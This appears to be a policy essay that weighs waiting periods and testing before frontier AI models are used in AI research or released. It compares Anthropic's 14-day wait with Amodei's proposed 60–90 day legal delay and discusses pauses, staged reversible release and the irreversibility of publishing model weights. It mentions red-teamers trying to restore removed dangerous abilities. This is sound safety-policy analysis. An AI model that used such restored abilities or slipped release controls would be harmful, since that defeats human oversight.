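| Anthropic's waiting period, described as an experiment | 14 days | Use of each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable |
| Amodei's proposal for a law | 60 to 90 days | The same kind of use |

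Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the proposed legal wait is several times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A waiting period is not itself evidence of safety. If testers ran 10,000 realistic tasks a day for 30 days without a failure, they could say with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such tasks. That limit is useful for common failures but far too weak for a failure that could be permanent. Testers would make better use of the time by trying to find flaws in the company's main safety argument.

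The US government's access comes from an executive order of June 2026 that disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the government forced Anthropic's withdrawal that month and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). That keeps companies from knowing what standard they have to meet and the public from knowing whether one exists.

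### Proof first, or release with limits

The argument for requiring proof of safety first is that a permanent failure leaves no chance to try again. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The group believes that making the risk very small will take many years, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align AI that far exceeds human abilities.

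Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and science, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. The criticism is fair, because a claim that the risks can be made "very small" needs a strong argument.

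Demanding proof of safety also has a problem, because no such proof exists for a general-purpose model and nobody can write the specification it would need. Taken literally, the demand would ban these models indefinitely. Some people would accept a ban, but they should defend it as one rather than present it as a test that a careful company could pass.

Delaying AI gives up some of its benefits, as delaying driverless cars did in RAND's study. But RAND's scenarios included no accident that could end the benefits permanently. Suppose a model would bring equal benefits every year for a century, unless a permanent failure ended them. Waiting a year gives up 1% of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than about one percentage point. If the failure would also destroy existing things worth nine times as much as all those benefits, a reduction of a tenth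 of a point is enough.

Waiting lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time well and nobody else releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days. A company that delays alone therefore gains little time, which is a reason to favor common rules over very long delays by one developer.

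The choice is easier when an official can separate the reversible steps from the irreversible ones. A company that keeps its weights secure can offer a model to a limited group, with its most dangerous abilities blocked, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This still carries some risk of permanent harm, so the company needs a tested argument about the worst cases before anyone gets access. Publishing the model's weights is irreversible and calls for much stronger evidence, including attempts by independent testers to restore the abilities the company removed. If they succeed and a restored ability could cause a disaster, the company should keep the weights private, since it can still publish them later.
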